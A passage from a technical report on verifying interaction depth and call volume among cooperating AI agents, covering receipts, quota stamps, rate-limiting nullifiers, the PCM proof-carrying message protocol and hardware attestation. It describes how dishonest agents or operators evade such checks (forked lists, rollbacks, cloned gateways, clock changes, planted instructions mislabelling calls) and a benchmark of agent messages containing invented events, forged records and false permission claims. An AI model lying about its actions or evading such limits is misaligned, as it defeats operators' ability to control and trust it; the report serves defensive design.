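|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous, private messages without cryptography | Yes | Yes |
| Asynchronous, encrypted messages broadcast to all | No, if under a third are Byzantine | Yes |
| Synchronous, 3t + 1 copies of each machine | No | No |
| Synchronous, encrypted broadcast without outside channels | No | No |
| Synchronous, encrypted broadcast with outside channels | No | Yes |

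### Counting only what honest machines observe

Researchers have also tried to define causes in a way that doesn't depend on dishonest machines. Misra and Kshemkalyani show that an honest machine can reliably detect a link between two events if at least one chain of messages between them passes only through honest machines. But nobody can tell whether such a chain exists, and Misra and Kshemkalyani call the result "of questionable practical use". For D, the reported depth is right if A, B and C are all honest, but D was trying to find out whether they are.

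Kuznets and colleagues similarly find that a single Byzantine agent in a chain can fake or hide evidence of an event, and can start a conversation while pretending to be part of a longer chain. If agents report directly and up to f of them may lie, the recipient needs matching reports from f + 1 agents before it can believe them. D usually has only C's report, which is not enough if even one agent may lie.

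*Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Causal Ordering* (Barbaraci and Cachin, 2026) begins with an attack that closely resembles a new root. An honest machine broadcasts a request, perhaps to register an attractive name. A dishonest machine reads the request in transit and sends its own request for the same name, listing no earlier causes. If it can also delay the original request, other machines receive the dishonest one first.

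Their remedy orders messages without relying on senders to report which earlier messages caused theirs. Each message has a label, and its content stays secret until more than (n − f)/2 honest machines have scheduled the label for delivery, where at most f of the n machines are Byzantine and n > 3f. If another sender's label first reaches an honest machine after that, it counts as later, whether or not its sender read the first message. A sender therefore cannot read a message and then send one that is ordered before it.

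The definition establishes which requests come after others, but not their depth. If the machines unseal Maria's order at noon, every request that first appears at 12:01 counts as coming after it, even if it comes from someone who has never heard of Maria.

### Which assumptions fit agents

The assumption that delays have no limit fits agents well, since a task can wait hours for a customer to reply. D can use a deadline to decide when to give up, but not to determine whether C read something before it wrote. Credentials also make it reasonable to assume that C can't impersonate B.

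Other assumptions are too favourable to D. Agents on the internet have no fixed list of members, C's operator can create new identities, and D normally hears only from C instead of collecting everyone's history. The impossibility proof holds even under the favourable assumptions, so D can't expect to do better without them. The positive results depend on those assumptions and also require either reliable timing or a ban on private channels, and nobody could enforce such a ban between companies that can email each other.

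The proof concerns guarantees, not how often a count will be wrong. If most operators are honest, most counts may still be right, but D can't tell which ones.

### When is a request part of the same interaction?

Even a perfect method for detecting the order of events would give D the wrong answer. Suppose C reads Maria's order at noon, at depth 9. Everything C sends afterwards comes later in Lamport's sense, even an unrelated request that evening to insure the company's own cars. If D measured depth by the longest chain of earlier messages, C could never again send a request with a depth below 10, and every busy agent would soon have the same problem.

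D needs to know whether the order led to the request, which depends on what happened inside C. Misra and Kshemkalyani prove that nobody can reliably verify events inside a Byzantine machine, because other machines may not have observed anything that would confirm them. If C is a language model, even its developers may not know. For example, the model may have noted at noon that Lisbon is busy in August, then used that note in the evening to ask D for a bulk discount.

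Merged requests are also difficult. C might collect forty orders, at depths from 2 to 9, and ask D for one price for all forty. One possible test of whether an order caused the request is whether C would have sent the request without it. This works well for Maria's missing date, since neither A nor B would have written again without the other's last message. But C would still have asked for a price if any one of the forty orders had been missing, so by this test none of them caused the request, which is wrong.

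Honest developers could use the following rule, which is proposed here and does not come from any standard. An agent should continue the old count if it needs the answer to finish a task that is still open, or if it would not have sent the request had it received no messages. When it merges tasks, it should take the greatest depth among them and add one. Under this rule, the evening request for the company's own cars starts a new count, and the request for forty prices has a depth of 10.

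This rule is strict on C, because one deep order uses up the depth available to the other thirty-nine. C could avoid this by sending the deep orders separately. The rule also leaves the bulk discount undecided, and D can't check whether C follows it.

### Requiring a signature on every root

D could refuse any new task unless a user or operator it recognises has signed message 0. If the signature covers the dates, the car and the first agent's name, C can't reuse it for another order and has to find somebody to sign again.

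It is hard to decide whose signatures D should accept. If operators can sign, C's operator can sign for C. If only people can sign, D needs a reliable list of people, and D's operator learns who each customer is. A rental company could still have an employee approve every request, or put the employee's key in a script, because a signature shows only that the key was used, not why. Nightly jobs would need either a person to approve them or a standing permission, which would let C start many tasks without asking again.

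Signatures are more useful for limiting the number of roots than for proving that they are genuine. If D recognises s signers, accepts R new tasks a day from each, and performs at most H steps per task, it performs at most

s × R × H

steps a day. With 50 signers, 20 tasks and 6 steps, this is 6,000. The bound works best in a closed group, such as a few insurers and rental companies that have agreed on who may sign.

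### Charging each root to its sender

D can also attribute each root to the peer that sent it, without checking whether the root is genuine. In the ring of three agents, if A accepts only 20 new tasks a day from C, the loop stops after C has restarted the count 20 times.

D should charge C more for a new task than for an ordinary request, because a new task can start a whole tree of further calls. The charge could depend on how many further hops C asks for, which is also a proposal made in this report. If each agent makes at most two calls, a request with h hops left can cause at most 2^(h+1) − 1 units of work, including D's own.

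| Further hops requested | Charge to C's allowance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 2,047 |

The units an agent takes for a request also cover the further calls that request allows. For a request with three hops left, D takes 15 units from C's allowance. One unit covers D's own work, and the other 14 cover two calls with two hops left, each of which uses 7 units of D's allowance at another agent. C no longer gains by labelling an old task as new, because ten further hops use the same number of units either way. An honest user who needs only three hops can ask for three and use few units.

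An allowance limits a loop better than a payment does. If A, B and C all charge each other the same price, each earns what it spends in every round, so the loop can continue and keep adding model fees. Once an allowance is used up, it doesn't come back until the next day.

Charging has the same weaknesses as D's other per-peer caps. Somebody else can use up C's allowance, and C's operator can get more allowances by creating more identities. A busy intermediary needs a large allowance, which lets it cheat more. A new company may get an allowance too small to do business.

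### Matching content and timing

D could compare each new task with recent ones and treat a close match as a continuation, but this only works if D has seen the task before. If Maria's order first reaches D through C, D has no earlier record to compare it with. To catch such cases, the agents would need a shared log of requests, and many companies would refuse to show competitors what their customers want.

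C can also avoid a match by rewording the order, changing a detail, or splitting a week's rental into two requests. The first two would also get the order past D's own memory of requests. A looser comparison would catch more of these changes, but it would also match more orders from different customers who happen to want similar cars.

Waiting makes matching much harder. Suppose a shared log receives two requests a second, and any two unrelated requests look alike with a probability of 1 in 10,000. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the comparisons as independent.) Over ten minutes, the log collects 1,200 requests, and a genuine new task has a chance of

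1 − 0.9999^1,200 ≈ 11%

of matching at least one of them. Over six hours, the log collects 43,200 requests, and the chance rises to almost 99%. A dishonest agent that waits six hours is then safe, because nearly every honest request looks just as suspicious.

When cheating is rare, most matches can be false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 new tasks are really old ones, and that matching finds 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or 999 genuine tasks. Only about 8% of its alarms are then correct. D therefore shouldn't refuse a request just because it matches an old task, but it could reasonably ask for a user's signature or allow fewer further hops.

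## How can a claimed volume of calls be checked?

D can count the requests that C sends it, so it can check a cap on that number without C's help. Other limits depend on what C does elsewhere. Suppose D and nineteen other insurers offer free quotes and have agreed that a rental company may request at most 1,000 a day from the whole group. If C requests 100 from each insurer, it gets 2,000 quotes, twice the limit, but no insurer counts more than 100.

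A claim about volume can refer to three different amounts:

- what C sent to D, which D counts itself
- what C sent to everyone, of which D sees only its own share
- how much work C did for B, who sees only an answer and a bill.

C has an incentive to understate its total, so that it appears to stay within the limit, and to overstate its bill, so that B pays more. D therefore needs evidence that C left nothing out of the total, and B needs evidence that C made nothing up on the bill. The bill is easier to check because C can show a record for each item, whereas records of some calls can't rule out others.

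### A total signed by C alone

Suppose C signs a statement that it made 400 requests today. D can later prove that C's operator signed it, but D can disprove the number only if D itself received more than 400 requests from C that day.

A signed list of calls is slightly better, because D can check that its own 100 calls are on it. But C can send every insurer a different list, containing that insurer's 100 calls and 300 others. Each of the twenty insurers then finds its own calls and a total of 400, and nobody notices the other 1,600.

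This is a fork, and the insurers can detect it only by comparing the lists they got from C. If they have to compare records anyway, they can use their own and don't need C's lists.

### Receipts signed by both sides

In a simple scheme, which doesn't come from any standard, C signs each request together with the date and a number it hasn't used before. D refuses unsigned requests and adds its own signature when it answers, which turns the request into a receipt. Both send a copy of each receipt to an auditor, who counts it once, whether one or both sides sent it.

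The auditor also has D's copies, so C can't lower the count by withholding its own. D can't add invented calls because it can't forge C's signature. If D answers a request but refuses to sign, the auditor can still count the request C signed, which D holds.

The auditor misses a call only if both parties hide it. If three of the twenty insurers collude with C's operator, they can hide 300 calls, and the auditor still finds 1,700. If twelve collude, the auditor finds 800, and C appears to have stayed within the limit. The auditor's count is therefore a minimum, just as a signed trace gives D only a minimum depth.

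This may not matter much if the limit is meant to protect the insurers. The honest ones have still received no more than 1,000 requests between them, and the other twelve have agreed to do the extra work. It matters more if the limit protects somebody else, such as a credit agency that every insurer has to consult for each quote.

Two colluding parties can also sign receipts for calls that never happened. C gains nothing from this under a cap, but it could charge B for the invented quotes or move up in a ranking that rewards busy agents.

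The auditor also learns how much business C does with each insurer. The parties can send hashes instead of the requests themselves, which hides what customers asked for but not who dealt with whom.

### Records that C's agent can't write

Receipts need the cooperation of every company that C calls. The protocol that Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, describes needs only a trusted service on C's side. PCM stands for Proof-Carrying Messages, and it works as follows:

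1. C's agent submits every tool call to an *attesting signer*, a service that the agent can't control. The signer holds the keys and adds each call to a log to which the agent can't write.
2. For important calls, a separate program makes the call and reports the result to the signer.
3. When C tells D that something happened, it attaches the relevant records and a short proof that they are in the log. For a log of a million records, this proof takes 20 hashes.
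4. D checks everything against the signer's public key, without contacting anyone, and classes the claim as proven, unproven or failed.

A claim counts as proven only if someone other than C's agent wrote the record that supports it. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the claim remains unproven. It fails if it is malformed or the records contradict it.

Ghosh tested this on 926 messages from real runs, in which programs ran software tests, fetched web pages, wrote files and asked people for approval. The labels came from what had happened, not from a verifier. The messages included 712 lies of sixteen types, among them invented events, forged records, repeated messages and claims of wider permissions than anyone had granted.

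Of the 712 lies, PCM rejected 626, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. The 10 it accepted relied on genuine but outdated records. In five of them, the sender cited a passing test run, but the same tests had failed after a later change to the code. Plain A2A, which doesn't check the claims in messages, accepted all 712.

In 72 cases, the agent's own report was the only evidence. Half of these claims were true and half were false, and PCM left all 72 unproven. This may be harsh on honest agents, but D would have no way to tell their reports from dishonest ones.

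An earlier run accepted 23 of 687 lies, and Ghosh got these results after fixing three flaws that the benchmark had exposed. The final version still missed two targets that Ghosh had set in advance: accepting no lies and proving at least 99% of well-supported honest claims (it proved 76 of 78). Ghosh also designed both the protocol and the lies, so an outsider might find other lies that the protocol would accept.

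PCM is much more useful to B than to D for checking call volume. Its four types of claim are that tests passed, that a person approved something, that a connection reached a certain server, and that a program wrote a certain file. C could use them to show B that it contacted the insurers on its bill. But C chooses which records to attach, and Ghosh states that PCM can't prove that no other call happened, so even genuine records don't rule out additional calls.

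Ghosh has designed an extension that would require C to send every record from a given call up to the latest one, with hashes linking the records so that C couldn't skip any. At about 1 KB per record, a complete account of C's 2,000 calls would take about 2 MB. The account would cover only one session, though, so C could start another or make some calls without telling the signer.

D also has to trust whoever runs the signer. Ghosh's protocol protects D from a misbehaving agent, but a dishonest operator of C who controls the signer can sign anything. The signer would have to belong to a company that D trusts, or C could keep its count in secure hardware. Ghosh mentions a related system, Notarized Agents, in which the service that receives a call signs the receipt, so the record doesn't depend on the caller's side.

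PCM adds little overhead compared with a call to a language model. A typical message takes about a millisecond to check and is between 1.9 and 11.7 KB long, depending on the claim it contains. The sender also waits about a second for its latest records to appear in the log.

### Stamps instead of claims

Instead of asking C for a total, the insurers could give it a fixed number of stamps. C would attach one to each request and get no more quotes once the stamps ran out. Walfish, Zamfirescu and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Quota Enforcement for Spam Control*, built such a system for email. Email has the same problem because a spammer might send only one message to each person but millions in total.

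A *quota allocator*, which everyone trusts, gives C a certificate with C's public key, an expiry date and a daily quota, here 1,000. C makes its own stamps by signing a number from 1 to 1,000 together with the date, and attaches the certificate. D checks the signatures, the number and the date, then asks a shared service, the *enforcer*, whether C has already used this stamp with another insurer.

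To check a stamp without showing it to the enforcer, D sends h(h(stamp)), where h is a hash function, and asks whether the enforcer has a record of it. If another insurer has cancelled the stamp, the enforcer returns h(stamp), which D can verify by hashing it once more. If the enforcer has no record, D accepts the request and sends h(stamp) for storage, which cancels the stamp.

The enforcer can't pretend that a fresh stamp is a used one, because nobody can compute h(stamp) from h(h(stamp)). It also doesn't learn who sent the request. But it can forget a stamp, or claim to have forgotten it, and then C can reuse that stamp.

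Walfish and colleagues worked out how often this would happen in an enforcer made up of n machines that don't trust one another. Each stamp has r machines that might store it. If a fraction p of all machines fail or cheat, the expected number of uses per stamp is less than

1/(1 − 2p) + pʳn.

With 8,000 machines, r = 5 and p = 0.1, this is 1.25 + 0.08 = 1.33. C could then make up to about 1,330 requests on a quota of 1,000. In a test with 40 machines, each stamp worked fewer than 1.5 times on average, even when a fifth of the machines were down.

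Walfish and colleagues needed thousands of machines because they wanted to handle 100 billion emails a day, but twenty insurers would need only one. A single machine in 2006 could store about 100 million new stamps a day for each gigabyte of memory. As long as the insurers' machine kept running and its operator was honest, each stamp would work only once.

Email can arrive late, so receivers also accept stamps from the day before. C could save Monday's stamps and make 2,000 requests on Tuesday. Over 30 days it could make at most 31,000 requests if each stamp works only once. Insurers' agents answer within seconds or minutes, so they could stop accepting the previous day's stamps much sooner.

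An insurer that colludes with C can accept stamps without cancelling them, and C can then use the same stamps elsewhere. Honest insurers are still protected, because together they accept only C's quota plus whatever reuse the enforcer lets through. As with receipts, only the colluding insurer does extra work.

Walfish and colleagues let senders give stamps away, so a company can buy a large quota and share it among its staff. The same rule would let C buy spare stamps from other rental companies, and a dishonest insurer could take the stamp from C's request and use it for its own request. D can prevent both by accepting only stamps that the caller has signed with its own key. Email users might object because signing makes them easy to identify, but D already knows who C is.

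The hardest decision is how many stamps each company should get. Walfish and colleagues leave this to the allocator and mention annual payments, driving licences and existing email accounts as possible criteria. The allocator also has to watch for Sybil identities, because a company with several identities would get several quotas.

### Quotas that hide the user

People who use an assistant may not want every website to recognise them. Privacy Pass, a set of internet standards, lets a website limit these users without identifying them. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how this could work for agents.

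Maria logs in to the platform that runs her assistant, and the platform lets her collect, for example, 100 tokens an hour from an issuer, each a permit for one request. Her software picks a random number for each token and disguises it. The issuer signs the disguised number, and her software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. A website can check the signature and see whether anyone has used the number there before. Neither the website nor the issuer can connect the number to Maria.

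This *blind signature* adds about half a kilobyte of traffic per request. The website has to trust the platform to give each user the right number of tokens. Cloudflare argues that a platform would have reason to do this, because an issuer could stop trusting a platform that gives out too many. This would be a weak safeguard if C's operator were the platform and C its only user.

In Cloudflare's description, each website keeps its own record of used numbers. C could therefore use the same token at all twenty insurers unless they shared a record, which would in effect be an enforcer. Maria has a good reason not to reuse a token, because two websites could compare records and link her visits, but that risk wouldn't deter C.

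*Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) describes a design from engineers at Apple and Cloudflare that is meant to be more efficient than such tokens. *Anonymous rate-limited credentials* (ARC) let a client use one credential up to a fixed number of times without revealing that the uses are connected. According to Cloudflare, a credential with a limit of N works up to N times at each website. This protects D but doesn't limit C's total, which could reach 20N across the group. The insurers could set N to 50 to keep the total at 1,000, but C would then get only 50 quotes from D even if it never called anyone else.

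ARC's future looks poor. The Privacy Pass working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force adopted it in October 2025, on condition that a panel of cryptographers approve it before the group finished its work (IETF, *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, 2025). The group gave up on ARC on 22 July 2026. According to the document history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026), it did so because it had found no attractive version that would stop even someone with a quantum computer from linking presentations. Both this draft and the one by Yun and colleagues expired on 3 September.

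The decision also affects the IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft from April that used ARC to cap each agent's requests. The draft allows for other implementations, so the idea could still work without ARC. It also acknowledges a drawback of anonymity, which is that a website can't keep a list of banned agents or audit an agent's behaviour if it can't recognise the agent.

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) work more like a prepaid card. The credential holds a number of credits, and after each use the server issues a new credential with a lower balance. The client therefore has to finish one request before starting the next, which would slow down C because it tends to ask several insurers at once. The IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026) fits ACT into Privacy Pass.

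A server needs the issuer's private key to check either an ACT or an ARC credential, which is a weakness of both. If twenty insurers all held that key, any of them could issue credits to whomever it favored. A shared key similarly let the hospital in Donno and colleagues' test raise its own payment limit. Cloudflare notes that versions using a public key for checking are possible but less efficient.

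### A secret that a second message exposes

*Rate-limiting nullifiers* (RLN) also keep the sender anonymous, but they expose anyone who exceeds the limit. *32/RLN-V1*, a specification by Challani, Whitehat and colleagues, allows one message per period and relies on the fact that two points determine a line.

Each member of a group has a secret number, a₀. For each period, the member's software computes a second number, a₁, by hashing the secret together with the period. The two numbers define the line

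y = a₀ + a₁x.

For every message, the sender has to reveal the point on this line where x is the hash of the message. Suppose C's secret is 1,234 and its a₁ for the hour after noon is 56. (Real values have dozens of digits.) If its first message has the hash 3, C reveals

y = 1,234 + 56 × 3 = 1,402.

D can't work out the secret from the point (3, 1,402), because a line through that point could start at any value. If C sends another message in the same hour with the hash 10, it has to reveal

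y = 1,234 + 56 × 10 = 1,794.

Anyone with both points can now find the slope, (1,794 − 1,402)/(10 − 3) = 56, and then the secret, 1,402 − 3 × 56 = 1,234. The group can use the secret to identify and remove C's membership, and can take any deposit C has made.

An hour later a₁ changes, perhaps to 91, and a message with the hash 4 gives the point (4, 1,598). Combining this with the first point gives a slope of 196 and the wrong secret, 814. C can therefore send one message an hour for years without revealing the secret.

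C could cheat by sending a point that isn't on its line. To prevent this, each message includes a *zero-knowledge proof* that the sender belongs to the group and computed the point correctly. The proof reveals nothing else. The message also contains a hash of a₁, which is the same for all of C's messages in that hour, so a receiver can tell that two points came from the same sender before it knows who the sender is.

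RLN is designed for networks where everyone receives every message. C's requests to insurers are private, so D may hold one point and another insurer the other. The insurers have to share their points, but they don't need an auditor to judge the case, because two points are enough proof. An insurer that colludes with C can withhold its point.

Unlike a stamp, a nullifier doesn't stop the extra message. If the insurers compare points only at the end of the day, C can send its full daily allowance of 1,000 messages to each of the twenty before then and get 20,000 quotes. If a quote is worth five cents, the extra 19,000 are worth $950, and a deposit smaller than that wouldn't deter C.

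Honest operators can also lose their deposits by accident. If a request times out and C's model rewords it before trying again, the new text has a different hash and reveals another point. C's code has to resend exactly the same text, which receivers discard as a duplicate. Running C on several servers is risky for the same reason. Gürel, Şen and Yayla (2026), in *Collaborative Rate Limiting Nullifier Signaling*, point out that the standard version ties each membership to a single secret key, so one party holds the identity, the permission to send and the liability for penalties.

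Challani and colleagues call RLN experimental. Nobody has audited the program that produces the proofs, and the group ceremony that should generate its keys securely hasn't taken place.

Ethereum researchers have adapted the idea to paid calls, including calls to language models. In the proposal by Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, a user pays a deposit P and gets numbered tickets, each with its own line. Using a ticket for two different requests exposes the secret. Each request may cost up to M, and the server refunds the difference if the actual cost is lower. To use ticket i, counting from 0, the user has to prove that

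(i + 1) × M ≤ P + R,

where R is the total of all refunds so far. With a deposit of $100 and a maximum of 50 cents per call, the user has 200 tickets at first. If calls actually cost ten cents each, the refunds raise this to 996.

The proposal prevents users from cheating the server, but a reader who replied to it pointed out that the server alone reports what each call cost. The server could keep part of every refund, and users couldn't dispute this without giving up their anonymity.

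### Work that appears only on a bill

B has the same problem with C. Suppose C bills B for twelve insurance quotes and 40,000 tokens of model use. B can check the quotes by asking for receipts that the insurers have signed. C could still invent quotes if an insurer colluded with it, so B may want to agree in advance on which insurers C can use.

The tokens are harder to check because no other company took part in C's reasoning. Customers of the large model providers have the same problem. According to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), most providers charge for all the text a model writes while it reasons but show the user only a summary. In one example, a request used 2,624 reasoning tokens. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes token inflation, in which a provider pads the hidden reasoning to raise the bill, from call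 inflation, which concerns the hidden calls an agent makes.

Researchers have proposed several ways to audit these counts. The method in *CoIn* (2025) relies on a third party that both sides trust. The provider commits to its hidden reasoning by publishing hashes of it, and the auditor checks a small sample to see whether it fits the answer. The auditor sees less than 4% of the tokens. It caught 94.7% of the attacks in the researchers' tests, but only 40.1% when the provider had forged just 10% of the tokens. A careful cheat would choose small amounts, but would also risk more with every bill. If each audit were an independent chance of 40.1%, five audits would expose the provider with a probability of

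1 − 0.599⁵ ≈ 92%.

*Predictive Auditing* trains a model to estimate, from the question and the answer alone, how long the reasoning should have been, and flags bills that are far from the estimate. The provider supplies the training data, so the auditor has to assume that the provider has not falsified them. A third method checks whether a provider's reported counts are statistically consistent over many requests.

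Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, found that a dishonest provider could evade all three auditors and over-report by between 51% and 1,469% on average, because each auditor relied on evidence from the provider. The 94.7% therefore looks optimistic. They conclude that a count needs evidence the provider doesn't control, such as hardware attestation, a cryptographic proof of the computation, or a third party that runs the request again. A second run would probably give B only a rough figure, since a language model's reasoning may differ in length each time.

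B may do better to pay C a fixed price per quote instead of paying by the token, so that C's hidden work no longer affects the bill. The reader who criticised Crapis and Buterin's refunds suggested something similar, with a flat price for each of a few maximum answer lengths, and estimated that users would pay 20% to 40% more because they wouldn't use their full allowance. A fixed price also reverses C's incentive, because C now saves money by doing less. It might ask two insurers where B expected twelve, which B can check with the insurers' receipts.

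### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it proves | Whom one has to trust | Cost per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| D's own count | How much C sent to D | Nobody, if D has checked C's credentials | Almost nothing |
| Total signed by C | That C's operator signed it | C | Almost nothing |
| Receipts signed by both sides | A minimum number of calls | The auditor, and at least one party to each call | Two signatures and two copies to the auditor |
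| PCM | That the listed calls took place | Whoever runs the signer and makes the calls | About 1 ms and 2 to 12 KB |
| Stamps | That honest receivers accept little more than the quota | The allocator, and the enforcer not to forget | Signature checks and two messages to the enforcer |
| Blind-signature tokens | That the issuer granted each request | The issuer and the user's platform | About 0.5 KB |
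| Rate-limiting nullifiers | Who exceeded the limit, once receivers compare points | Receivers to share points, and the unaudited proof software | One zero-knowledge proof, plus storage until the period ends |
| Token-count audits | That a count looks plausible | The provider's own evidence | Extra work for an auditor |

Stamps are the best choice for the twenty insurers. They already know their customers, so they don't need the anonymous methods, and a single server could cancel all their stamps. Receipts are better for companies that can't agree on quotas beforehand but are willing to settle accounts afterwards.

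Stamps also work when some insurers are slow to join. D can require them from the day it joins, and C's requests to D will then count against C's quota. The scheme doesn't limit C's calls to insurers that haven't joined, so they have to rely on their own caps until they do.

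## What does hardware attestation add?

A record of C's calls is only as reliable as the program that writes it, and C's operator controls that program. Special hardware can limit that control. Many server processors offer a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected area where a program can run without the rest of the machine being able to read or change its data. *TEE.fail*, a research page from Georgia Tech, describes such protection for entire virtual machines and graphics processors. *Remote attestation* lets D check which program C runs in the protected area.

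### How C's gateway proves which program it runs

Suppose C's operator installs a gateway between C's agent and the outside world. Its code adds one to the depth of each request and blocks any request deeper than 10. D wants evidence that C runs this code and not an altered version. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides the work of producing and checking such evidence between several roles.

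| Role | Task | In the car order |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | C's gateway and its machine |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the approved values | The gateway's developer |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the approved values | A service that D trusts |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | D |

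The check works as follows:

1. C's machine computes a hash of the gateway's code before starting it. This hash is the *measurement*.
2. The verifier sends C a nonce, in this case a fresh random number.
3. The hardware signs the measurement, the nonce and the gateway's public key. It uses an attestation key that C's operator can't read.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurement with the approved value.
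5. The verifier signs a result, and D decides whether to accept requests that carry the gateway's signature.

The nonce stops C from reusing evidence produced before it swapped the program. The public key stops the trick in which C passes the verifier's challenge to an honest gateway elsewhere and then sends D requests from its own program.

A hash of the gateway alone would prove little if C could alter the operating system underneath it. Birkholz and colleagues therefore describe evidence in layers. Code in read-only memory measures the program that loads the operating system, that program measures the operating system's core, and the core can measure the application. Nothing measures the first layer, so the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's assurance about it.

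In what Birkholz and colleagues call the background-check model, D receives the evidence from C and forwards it to the verifier. In their passport model, C gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it to anyone who asks. The passport model suits a company that calls twenty insurers, because one check works for all of them, but if the result is valid for an hour, the machine may change in that time. Even evidence produced with a fresh nonce can be slightly out of date, because the machine's state can change immediately afterward.

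### What D knows after the check

D now knows that the approved code handled this message, which means C's gateway added one to the depth it received and the total was within the limit. A signed trace alone can't show this, because two dishonest operators could sign an invented hand-over. Attestation prevents that if their signing keys exist only inside approved gateways.

D cannot verify that the number C received was right. If B runs ordinary software and writes 1 instead of 2, C's gateway will write 2 instead of 3, and D will get a valid attestation for a false depth. To prevent this, every agent before D would need an attested gateway. Until then, a gateway could report how many of the latest hops ran through attested gateways, and D could treat anything earlier as unverified.

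C's operator can also send requests to D by a second path that has no gateway. D can close this path by refusing requests without an attested signature, but the operator could then copy B's order and submit it to the gateway as a message from a new customer. The gateway would correctly start counting from zero, so the new-root problem would arise again.

The gateway also has to know which incoming request led to an outgoing call before it can calculate the call's depth. If C's model works on forty orders at once and labels each call with an order number, the gateway depends on the model's labels. A planted instruction could then make the model label a deep order's call with a shallow order's number.

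C's developers could instead run a separate copy of the agent for each order, with no shared memory and no connection except through the gateway. Every call from a copy would then belong to its order. They could also let one copy handle all orders and have the gateway apply the earlier rule for merged tasks, taking the greatest depth among all open orders and adding one. This is simpler but just as strict on C as before.

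### Why not attest the model?

C could also put its language model in a TEE, and D could check the hash of the model's file. D would then know which model C uses, but not what the model will do. A model's output depends on the text it reads and often on random numbers. Using the same model, C could request one quote for Maria's order and four hundred for the next, because the second order contained a planted instruction. The measurement can include the operator's standing instructions, but not messages that arrive later.

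A developer can read the gateway's rule, which is to add one to the count and refuse requests above 10, and check that it holds for every possible request. Nobody can currently do this for a large language model, so it is better to attest a small program that limits the model, whatever the model does.

A platform that advertises attested agents may be attesting something other than the interaction limit. For example, Birkholz and colleagues list a use in which a manufacturer releases a machine-learning model only to a device that passes a check, so that customers can't copy the model. That check doesn't limit the model's calls. D's operator should find out whether the measurement covers the limit. If the limit of 10 is in a settings file outside the measured program, C's operator can change it to 1,000 without changing the hash. Evidence can include configuration data, so the verifier can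 check the setting too.

### Old states and second copies

The gateway could also enforce a volume limit, such as the 1,000 quotes a day that C may request from the twenty insurers. Each request includes its depth, but the gateway has to keep the day's total itself, and would save it to disk so that it is not lost in a restart.

C's operator can exploit this with a *rollback*. In the morning, when the total is 0, the operator copies the saved file. After 1,000 requests, the operator stops the gateway, puts the old file back and restarts the gateway. Encryption doesn't help, because the old file is genuine, and neither does attestation, because the program hasn't changed. With 19 rollbacks, C can make 20,000 requests. The operator can also reach 20,000 by running twenty copies of the gateway at once, each with its own total (*cloning*).

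Changing the clock is even easier. Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have no clock of their own and can't trust the one outside. C's operator could therefore set the machine's clock to tomorrow and get another day's allowance. To prevent this, the gateway can include the date in every signed request and keep a separate count for each date, while the insurers accept only requests with today's date.

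### A counter that only goes up

Rollbacks fail if part of the state is stored in hardware that can't revert to an earlier state. Levin, Douceur and colleagues (2009) designed such a device in *TrInc*. The device, which they call a trinket, contains little more than a counter and a secret key. It can plug into a USB port and needs no information about the computer.

Suppose the counter in C's trinket is at 7, and C wants a quote from D. C's software gives the trinket a hash of the request and asks for the value 8. The trinket signs a statement containing its own identity, the counter's identity, the old value 7, the new value 8 and the hash, and moves the counter to 8. If C then asks for 8 again, for a different request to insurer E, the signed statement shows 8 as both the old and the new value. E rejects it because a new request must raise the counter.

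If D sends a nonce and C's trinket signs it in a statement with two equal values, D learns the counter's current value.

With such counters, the insurers could enforce C's quota without the shared service that cancels stamps. (This scheme is this report's proposal, not Levin and colleagues'.) Each morning, one insurer sends C a nonce and learns the counter's current value. If it is 48,200, all twenty insurers accept only requests with values from 48,201 to 49,200 that day, and each refuses a value it has already seen from C. C can then make at most 1,000 different requests, and the insurers don't have to compare records during the day.

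Each request must name the insurer it is for, since otherwise C could send one signed request to all twenty. Levin and colleagues found a similar gap in BitTorrent, where people download a file by exchanging pieces of it. Some users gain by hiding pieces they already have. If the trinket signs only the list of pieces, a user who receives two pieces from two people can show both the same statement and leave out an earlier piece. Levin and colleagues therefore add the latest piece to the statement, so every piece needs a new value. In a representative test run, a user who hid pieces took 27% longer to download the file than the others did on average.

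A trinket's owner can create new counters at any time. Each has a new identity and starts at 0, so the insurers have to register one particular counter for each company. They also have to make sure that C's operator doesn't register a second company with a second trinket.

Attested gateways can use the same device against rollbacks. Every time the gateway saves its total to a file, it raises the counter and writes the counter's new value into that file. When it restarts, it compares the value in the file with the counter. If the file contains 41 and the counter is at 57, the file is old and the gateway does not run.

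The hardware was slow in 2009. On a smartcard, raising the counter took about 230 milliseconds with a public-key signature and 129 with a key that all participants' trinkets shared. At the slower rate, 1,000 requests would need almost four minutes of signing. Levin and colleagues attribute the slowness to the hardware's purpose, which is normally to perform a few operations when a computer starts. A gateway can reserve requests in blocks of 50, so that 1,000 requests need only 20 increases. It records each block as used before starting it, so a restart wastes at most 50 requests and never gives C extra ones.

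### A log that C can't shorten

A counter can show how many requests C has signed, but not what they were. Chun, Maniatis and colleagues (2007) earlier proposed a protected log called A2M in *Attested Append-Only Memory*. A program can add entries to the log but can't replace any. With each new entry, the log computes a running hash of all entries so far.

Suppose C has logged 412 requests. D sends a nonce and asks for the end of the log, and A2M signs a reply with the nonce, the position 412 and the running hash. C now has to show D 412 entries that produce the same hash, so it can't leave one out or stop at 400. As long as every insurer refuses requests that C hasn't logged, the log can rule out further requests, which Ghosh's records of tool calls couldn't do for further calls.

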